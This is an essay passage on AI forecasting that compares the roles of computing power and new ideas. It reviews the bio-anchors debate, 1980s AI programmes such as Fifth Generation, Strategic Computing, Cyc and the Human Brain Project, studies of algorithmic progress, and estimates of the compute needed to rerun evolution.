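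In the comments, several readers objected that Yudkowsky had treated Moravec unfairly. His imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted the 1988 book, which predicts only that the computing power would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030. Another reader found a passage about "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have pushed his dates back between 1988 and 1998, but both passages come from the 1988 book, so the critics were right. Yudkowsky's general argument still holds, but he loses his best example of a forecast that had already failed.

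Carl Shulman, another reader, defended hardware forecasts on practical grounds. He argued that computing power had grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few, so a forecaster should pay most attention to the input that changes most. Vanessa Kosoy answered that a constant number of researchers still keeps producing new algorithms. In the notation above, *K* rises even when the number of researchers doesn't, so a forecaster can't get the date from a graph of *H* alone.

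Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the estimate, which was to give a rough latest date for a human-level system. He argued that if people can afford to train such a system by a known and very wasteful method in 2050, they will probably have one by then, by that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had already objected that this assumes the wasteful method works at all. He suspected that a model of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large it became. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design might well work. He also called Moravec's forecast "impressively good" compared with the usual assumption in 1988 that nothing of the kind would happen for a very long time.

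Five years later, most people in the debate think Cotra's date was too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander traces the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed, based largely on a study of image recognition, that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and she had warned that she had spent little time on this estimate. Epoch's later figure for frontier AI was 3 times a year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 she had forecast. If human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, reaching it would take nearly 22 years at the forecast rate and less than 12 at the actual rate.

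The mistake was in how fast *R* falls as people learn more, which Yudkowsky had said forecasters did not know. But *R* seems to have fallen at a fairly steady, measurable rate, whereas he had expected changes of method too abrupt for that. Alexander thinks no such change has happened. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that one has, citing models that reason at length before answering. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, although earlier versions had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A good deal of the improvement therefore came from a method outside Cotra's model. Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT-3's design also remains hard to judge, because developers changed the training as well as the scale.

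*Contra Alexander's Half Defence* also explains when a chain of rough guesses can be trusted. If five guesses are multiplied together, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is still useful, typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. But the method fails completely if one of the guesses is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. Cotra's figure for evolution consisted mostly of computation by nematode worms. Alexander had already argued that removing the extreme estimates barely changes her date. That answers the objection to the arithmetic, but it gives no independent reason to believe the estimates in the middle.

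### Japan's Fifth Generation

Governments and companies have also funded large attempts to build intelligent machines, but the programmes of the 1980s mostly had narrower aims than human-level AI. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of that decade was about expert systems, each of which handled one kind of problem.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than $400 million on it over ten years. The planners wanted computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. They chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, it can deduce that Socrates is mortal. They aimed to build parallel machines that would make 100 million to 1 billion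 such deductions a second.

The engineers reached the lower end of that range, but the project did not produce the conversational computers. An American panel under Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, reported in 1993 that the project had done little to advance AI itself. By then the project had dropped its language goals or passed them to others. Ordinary workstations had also improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy specialised logic machines.

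A standard logic program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. To gain speed by using many processors at once, the Japanese researchers adopted a language that commits to one rule and does not go back. This made programs easier to run in parallel but removed the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for reasoning.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

American officials used the Japanese project to win support for their own. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative's stated goal was machine intelligence, to be demonstrated in a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* (2018) reviews a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

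DARPA planned to develop hardware, software and applications at the same time. New chips would make faster parallel computers possible, and those would run much larger expert systems to control the vehicle and advise the pilot. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems that had 30,000 rules and applied 12,000 a second, on machines that would reach a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992.

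The hardware arrived, but the expert systems did not grow as planned. DARPA supported many of the parallel designs that later computers built on. It also supported MOSIS, a service that turned researchers' chip designs into working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. For expert systems, progress was slower. The 475 rules in MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken twenty person-years to produce. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA hired two companies to speed up the work with general-purpose tools, and four years into the programme a new manager was preparing to end their contracts. Larger collections of rules also became hard to understand, and nobody had a theory of how to organize them.

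The driverless vehicle weighed eight tons and used a camera to find the edge of the road, a method that worked on some days and failed on others. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles all disrupted it, as did reflections from polished pebbles in the surface when the autumn sun was low. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to give regular demonstrations and could not risk a public failure, so its engineers concentrated on passing the next one. Another company on the project, ADS, wrote an obstacle-avoidance method that worked only on roads, so its engineers could not test it in a parking lot.

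The programme did produce some useful AI. One planning system, DART, helped organize transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Roland and Shiman, it saved the military more than the whole initiative had cost. Gwern adds that the savings could equally reflect how inefficient the planning had been before. Research on driverless vehicles also continued, leading to DARPA's later desert races and eventually to Waymo's taxis.

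Roland and Shiman wrote that the programme failed "for want of connection", because one part was missing and the others depended on it. They had started out believing that people and politics shape technology, but somewhat reluctantly concluded that the state of the technology had decided the outcome. Gwern agrees, and says that AI at the time had too little computing power and no methods that could have used more. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's explanation that neural networks failed in the same period because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some technical details wrong.

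### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American computer companies had formed in response to Japan. He believed expert systems broke down outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, and set out to supply it by hand. His staff wrote statements such as "people sleep at night" in a logical language, and the program drew conclusions from them. When the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994, Cyc answered a search for "someone relaxing" with a picture of men in beachwear holding surfboards. The caption didn't mention relaxing, but Cyc could connect surfing with recreation. Cyc struggled with many of the everyday questions Pratt had brought.

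In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1991) argued that a program performs a complex task well mainly because it knows a great deal about the world. To cope with the unexpected, it has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject, so it needs to know about almost everything. They expected learning to be slow at first, because a program understands new information by relating it to what it already knows. People would therefore have to enter the first few million facts by hand. After that the program could learn mostly by reading, and eventually it would make its own discoveries. They hoped reading would take over from hand entry during the 1990s.

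Cyc combined an insight-driven theory with a brute-force plan that called for labour more than computing. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. In *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at about 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million statements. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading.

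Nobody has shown exactly why, because most of the system was private. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation of it. One difficulty is that ordinary sentences are full of ambiguity and exceptions, so a program may need most of the common sense it is supposed to get from reading before it can read reliably. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a few million hand-written facts would be enough to solve this problem. Language models avoided it by learning from raw text without first translating it into logic. They are evidence that intelligence needs broad knowledge, and strong evidence that people don't have to enter that knowledge by hand.

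### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said he could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 and received €607 million in total, of which the EU paid €406 million.

Markram planned to collect data on the types of neuron and their connections, find the general rules that govern them, and use those rules to fill in what nobody had measured. A supercomputer would then calculate how all the neurons behaved together. In principle, this could reproduce intelligence without a theory of how it works.

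Many neuroscientists thought the attempt was premature. In July 2014, less than a year after the start, more than 150 of them signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project, and hundreds more added their names. They objected to its management and to a decision to cut back research on thought and behaviour, which they needed to judge whether a simulation was working correctly. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015 and found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations. Markram lost control of the project, and its new leaders turned it into a broader programme of brain research and shared computing tools.

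That programme produced detailed maps of the human brain and computer models that help surgeons plan operations for epilepsy. It did not produce a simulated human brain. The critics said this was because a simulation needs the right data and a way of testing it, and more computing could not replace either.

### What the budgets could buy

By Moravec's standard, the programmes of the 1980s could not have succeeded. Matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, and a MIPS cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990. If DARPA had spent its entire billion dollars on computers, it could have bought 0.1% of the required computing power at the earlier price or 1% at the later one.

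| Programme | Approximate cost | Computing power it sought | Compared with Moravec's estimate for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | $400 million | 100 million to 1 billion deductions a second | At most about 1%, if a deduction takes 1,000 instructions |
| Strategic Computing | $1 billion | 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second by 1992 | 0.001% |
| Cyc | $200 million | No target | Not applicable |
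| Human Brain Project | €607 million | About 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second | 10,000 times as much |

DARPA's target of a billion operations a second equals Moravec's estimate for a single retina. By his estimate, the driverless vehicle needed about that much just to process an image as well as one human eye does, and the engineers had to work with less. A believer in brute force would therefore have predicted its failure.

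The Human Brain Project needed far more computing power than Moravec's figure because its goal was to copy the brain's components. The first supercomputer to pass 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on the standard test appeared in the United States in 2022, a year before the project ended, and Europe's first followed in 2025. A faster machine would not have been enough to copy a human brain, because nobody knew how one was wired.

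None of these programmes, then, tested whether enough computing produces intelligence, but they do give some evidence about particular methods. Expert systems and Cyc now have far more computing available, since a cheap computer today is thousands of times as fast as the machines DARPA wanted for its 30,000 rules. Yet nobody has produced general intelligence by running the old rules faster. This counts against the simplest version of the brute-force view, that any reasonable method will work once the hardware is good enough.

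Lenat's project is also a reason to be less confident in insight. Lenat and Feigenbaum were experts who had thought hard about what was missing, and they were partly right. Yet Lenat worked on their solution for almost forty years without producing a machine that could teach itself. A funder in 1984 had no reliable way to tell a real insight from a plausible one, and a bigger budget would mainly have bought more hand-written statements.

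Nobody tried pure brute force, but Moravec had sketched a plan for it. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations a second, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. He thought this would cost a few billion dollars, and that researchers could evolve the algorithms on the machine as it grew. He later raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, so even if the government had funded the plan and everything had worked, the machine would have had 1% of the power he eventually thought it needed when it was finished in the mid-1980s.

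## How much progress came from computing and how much from ideas

The programmes of the 1980s lacked both computing power and methods that could have used it, so their failure doesn't show which shortage mattered more. Fields that have made steady progress provide better evidence. Some researchers collect the records of many systems and calculate how closely performance followed computing power. Others choose a fixed level of performance and measure how much less computing newer systems need to reach it. A few run old and new methods side by side.

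The most direct comparison comes from a test described in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The test used programs that search for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. A team ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better methods had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

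### Five fields that used more computing

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied five fields. For each, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
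|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

In every field, each further gain of the same size took ten times as much computing, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing power.

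Some of the data are limited. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five reported enough detail to work out how much computing was used. The team had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because their records were too sparse or looked unreliable. The BP figure also excludes a long-term trend, because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easier sites.

A more serious problem is that methods improved while computers got faster, so a line fitted to computing alone also picks up the effect of better methods. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they count the changes in method needed to use more computing as part of computing's contribution. They defend the causal claim by pointing to experiments within each field. The American weather agency, for example, can let a forecast that normally takes an hour to compute run for two, to see whether twice the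 computing would improve it. Such experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but they cannot show that it produced 94% of the improvement.

In chess, computing explains 88% of the variation in how well programs played. Yet the same paper cites a test which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more hardware. McCarthy was therefore right that champion-level chess needed far less computing than Deep Blue used. The 88% figure describes how programs actually improved, and is weak evidence of how far better ideas could have taken them on the computers available at the time.

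Computing explains much less of the progress in Go, where a new search method brought a sudden improvement in 2006. Even so, by the paper's rough estimate, AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to beat Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov.

### Dividing the growth in effective compute

Researchers usually separate the contributions of computing and ideas to progress in neural networks by calculating effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. A new method that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance doubles the effective compute of any budget.

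Because the two factors multiply, their shares only add up to 100% if we take logarithms. Suppose that training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, so effective compute grows 15 times:

log<sub>10</sub>15 = log<sub>10</sub>5 + log<sub>10</sub>3

1.176 = 0.699 + 0.477

Computing's share is 0.699/1.176, or 59%, which leaves 41% for efficiency. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold and the logarithms sum to 0.699 + 1.000 = 1.699. Computing's share then falls to 41% and efficiency's rises to 59%. Changing only the estimate of efficiency growth reverses the shares.

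The efficiency estimate depends on the level of performance chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that later image-recognition networks could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the compute. Ideas would have looked less important with an easier target, because early methods could have reached it with a little more computing. If the target were much harder, early methods might never reach it at any realistic budget, and almost all the progress would appear to come from ideas.

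### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues avoided relying on one target by fitting a formula to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

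*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* e<sup>*a*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* e<sup>*b*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

Here *Y* is the date of publication, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a starting date, and *a* and *b* are the rates of improvement. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

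At that rate, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. The base-10 logarithms of these two factors are 4.34 and 6, so on a logarithmic scale computing accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute.

The researchers also estimated how much each factor had improved the models' predictions by averaging the improvement from adding it over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and more training data accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains, and better methods for 5% to 40%. The share from better methods shrank over time, from about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to about 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The team found no clear slowdown in the invention of better methods, but spending on computing had grown faster.

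This is probably the best statistical evidence for the brute-force view, but it has major weaknesses. The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation, because no pair of models in the data shows a saving close to that size. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets together, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula assumes that everyone publishing at the same time has equally good methods, although some laboratories are clearly ahead of others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower once this assumption is corrected.

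### Ideas that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced that compute by less than half. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so several of the ideas evidently addressed the same problem.

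The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with size. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The other changes made about the same difference at every size tested.

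Extending these trends to the budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found accounts for a factor of 3.7, and everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of a typical large budget in 2023. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM.

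If the result holds, the usual accounting credits ideas with gains that came from spending. Suppose a developer trains the same modern transformer every year and increases only the budget. The transformer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because its advantage grows with scale, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. Using the logarithms of 4.1 and 1.63, the usual method would assign 26% of the developer's progress to better algorithms, even though nobody had a new idea that year.

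The transformer still mattered, because the same budgets would have bought much less progress without it. The gain depended on both the idea and the money, so any way of dividing it between them requires an arbitrary choice.

### Faster estimates

Later studies cover newer models and mostly find faster improvement, with very wide ranges. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to rate 179 models on 38 tests. They then related each model's capability, *C*, to its training compute, *F*:

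*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The constant *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. To estimate *k*, the researchers needed groups of models that differed only in scale, and they had enough data for just three, all from Meta's Llama series. If computing seems to help less, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to methods and data, so the results depend on which group is used. On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate was fivefold with the first Llama group, fourfold with the second and 20-fold with the third, and the full range ran from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

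The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now called, published an even higher figure. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of several capability levels had fallen since 2023. One way of averaging gave a 57-fold fall each year and another gave 16-fold. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, a sign of how few models set each trend. After considering other evidence, he guessed 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

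Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a level already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Developers can train a small model on text written by a larger one, so part of the saving depends on the money spent on the larger model. Newer models also reason at length, which moves some of the computing from training to use. Scher compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, but cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens.

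In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both of the Epoch studies, gave a best guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He acknowledged that these numbers could easily change. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but to Ho the two designs didn't look different enough to explain that. He suspected that much of the gain had come from better data, along with ideas whose benefits appear at scale.

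### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the first explanation by training small models on different combinations of model designs and text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient at answering a set of fairly easy test questions, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made it only about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times a year, compared with the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han still found the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, since neither needed the other to work. Treating their effects as separate and additive accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores.

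Better data could count as either insight or brute force. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection consisted of pages selected by a program trained to predict which ones would improve a model. That filter was a clever idea, but developers find good filters by training many models and comparing them. They also spend billions of dollars on data and use large models to write more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that forecasters mislead people when they call all progress not explained by computing "algorithmic progress".

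The experiment probably exaggerates the value of data because it was run at a small scale, and a small model has less capacity to spare for poor text than a large one. New designs may also matter more than the 3.7 suggests. Patel and Han think the designs contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they kept the calculations stable and fitted them into the available memory. A measure of how much compute a design saves does not include that benefit.

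The next table shows computing's share of the growth in effective compute under each central estimate, assuming that training compute grows fivefold each year.

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 times | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 59% |
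| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 47% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10 times | 41% |
| MIRI, catching up | 20 times | 35% |

With Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times, computing's share could be anywhere from 29% to 70%. Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that all put the improvement at about 3 or 4 times a year, but one is the study of training compute up to 2023, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of using models.

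### Ideas that came from large experiments

Even a perfect measurement of efficiency would not show how much computing people needed to find the ideas. Hoffmann and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find the right balance between model size and training text. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory with small computers could not have known which ones to keep. Millidge makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which began to work well partly because language models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks and earn a reward.

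A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computing had never fallen, people would not have found most of the new methods, because they could not have afforded the trial and error. This weakens the case for insight based on running new programs on old machines. The chess program that could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 computer was developed through decades of testing on faster ones. Although the 1994 machine was powerful enough, this does not show that anyone could have written the program then.

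AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked them in 2016 how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much research effort, or with half as much funding. It also told them that the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 and asked how much less progress there would have been if it had fallen only by a factor of 5. Respondents generally expected the slower fall in prices to reduce progress more than halving research effort would.

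Their answers support the view that computing set the pace, but the two questions don't describe equal cuts. The hardware question makes computing four times as expensive, whereas the research question only halves the effort. The respondents were also guessing about a history that never happened. Researchers may think that somebody else would soon have made most discoveries, and so expect little harm from losing half their colleagues.

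### What would settle it

The strongest evidence for the brute-force view would be an old design that performed about as well as current models when given a current budget and current data. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, an LSTM would need thousands of times more compute to match them. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, it would take just under six years to grow by a factor of 3,360, and longer to close the gap if the gap widens with scale. Money could then eventually replace a decade of ideas, though at an enormous price. Nobody has tried it, and LSTMs are hard to train on many processors at once because they read tokens in order.

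The strongest evidence for the insight view would be a new method that matched current models using no more compute than older models did. Epoch AI gives the partial example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. But gpt-oss-20b may have learned from larger models, in which case this comparison leaves out much of the compute behind its performance. A stronger test would exclude help from larger models and methods that people needed larger experiments to discover.

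The experiments that most clearly separate the effects of computing from those of ideas are also the smallest. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP uses a million times as much compute as the largest runs by Patel and Han. Repeating their comparison at that size would require a company to spend a very large budget on designs and data it knows are obsolete.

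## Whether raw search or brain copying could replace understanding

The purest brute-force approach would use almost no ideas about intelligence. Evolution produced human minds through a search that required no understanding of them, so people with enough computing power might repeat that search. Engineers might also scan a human brain, which is already a working design, and copy it.

### Rerunning evolution

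Moravec didn't tell Hanson how he arrived at his limit of 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments for the evolution of human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive today, so Moravec cannot have been counting every animal. He may have counted only the line that led to humans, since ten billion animals per generation over a hundred million generations comes to 10<sup>18</sup>.

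Repeating each experiment would also take computing power. If a trial lasts a year and needs 1 MIPS, which Moravec considered insect brainpower, all the trials together would take about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations, and more if the animals have larger brains.

Cotra's 2020 estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems have ever performed is much higher. She treated it as a rough upper limit and gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs:

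- Neurons have existed for about a billion years, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.
- About 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any given time.
- The average animal's nervous system performed 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP a second, about as much as a nematode worm's.

Multiplying these gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, a large language model released in 2025. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as large. If training compute grows fivefold every year, the time needed to close the gap is

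log<sub>10</sub>(2 × 10<sup>14</sup>) / log<sub>10</sub>5 = 14.3 / 0.70 ≈ 20 years

The starting point hardly matters, because starting from a training run ten times as large would bring the date forward by less than a year and a half. The growth rate matters more. Astral Codex Ten cites growth of 3.6 times a year, which would make the wait about 26 years.

The figure of 10<sup>41</sup> is far less certain than either of these. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals and estimated that 10<sup>25</sup> are alive at any time. A program that models whole groups of neurons might need only one FLOP a second for each neuron, while a very detailed model could need more than 10<sup>10</sup>. Over a billion years, that gives a range from 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to more than 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. (Their published range starts a thousand times lower, but their own inputs don't support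 that figure.) Cotra's estimate is therefore close to the low end of the range, which assumes that simulating a neuron takes very little computation.

Energy provides another check on Cotra's figure. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil started from the Earth's energy supply and the theoretical minimum energy for a computation. Ahuja and Schmidt give his result as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. When they assumed instead that living things compute as efficiently as the human body, they got 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP. They consider this an upper limit because most organisms are probably less efficient. If they are right, Cotra's figure is a little too high.

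Training compute could not keep growing fivefold a year for two decades without an extraordinary fall in prices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, or about 4,000 times as much after 20 years. Spending would have to grow 50-billion-fold to make up the difference. If the first training run cost $500 million, the last would cost about 200,000 times what the world produces in a year. Today's chips perform roughly 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, so the last run would also need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 18,000 years. If spending stopped at $1 trillion and hardware kept improving at the same rate, it would take more than sixty years to reach that much computing.

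### The environment and luck

Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world they live in. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that this omission could make her estimate far too low. Cotra had considered the problem and expected the computation for the environment to remain manageable, pointing out that programs that play video games use about as much computing as the games themselves.

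In the comments on Sempere's post, one reader tried to work out whether the environment would fit into Cotra's budget. If the environment uses less than half as much computing as the animals' brains, each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface gets about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP a second, roughly the power of a good graphics card. The reader thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. But giving every worm a weak graphics card would multiply the total computing needed by about ten million. Others replied that animals and objects would move between squares, and that so much interaction would make the work hard to divide among processors.

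Ahuja and Schmidt had planned to settle the question, but they gave up after about twenty hours because they found no reliable way to estimate how simple the simulated world could be. The lowest estimate they collected adds a negligible amount of computation, and the highest is 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, for simulating every molecule on Earth. Intelligence seems unlikely to depend on every molecule, so the highest figure is a poor guide to what an engineer would need. But the lowest holds only if somebody knows which parts of the world can safely be left out.

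Evolution may also have been very lucky. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both cases, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve. Human existence therefore doesn't obviously show that intelligence is easy to evolve. If it takes extraordinary luck, a perfect simulation of one Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it.

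Some philosophers treat us as a random sample of all the observers who exist, and on that view our existence is not evidence for either universe. Others think our existence is evidence for a universe with many observers, which makes it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that would still count on the first, more cautious view, and found some in abilities that evolved more than once.

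The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants also became intelligent independently of our ancestors. This is good evidence that these abilities did not require extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and none of them reached human-level intelligence. A lucky step could still have come before their common ancestor or after the abilities they share with us evolved. Erdil's allowance for luck raises Cotra's figure by up to a factor of a million.

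The next table shows how long it would take to reach each estimate, starting from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Estimate | FLOP | Wait at 5 times a year | Wait at 1.5 times a year (cheaper hardware only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's trials, at insect brainpower | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 7 years | 27 years |
| Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> | 20 years | 81 years |
| Cotra, with the largest allowance for luck | 10<sup>47</sup> | 29 years | 115 years |
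| Shulman and Bostrom, very detailed neurons | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 35 years | 141 years |
| Every molecule on Earth | 10<sup>60</sup> | 48 years | 189 years |

### What a simulated evolution would need

Engineers could probably do much better than nature. Much of natural selection was for things like resistance to parasites, and it often favoured animals that matured quickly over clever ones. Evolution also repeatedly produced mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and that they had no good way to choose between these numbers. McCarthy had noted in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that some possible designs could not have evolved, so engineers could use designs that were unavailable to nature.

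Cutting Cotra's estimate by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup> would bring it to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, which is about six years away at fivefold growth. But researchers would have to know how to achieve that saving. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests, which someone would have to design to reward general intelligence rather than tricks that earn a high score. The researchers would also have to decide how a genome describes a brain and what kind of world the creatures live in. They would need to understand a good deal about what produces the resulting minds, even without a theory of how those minds work.

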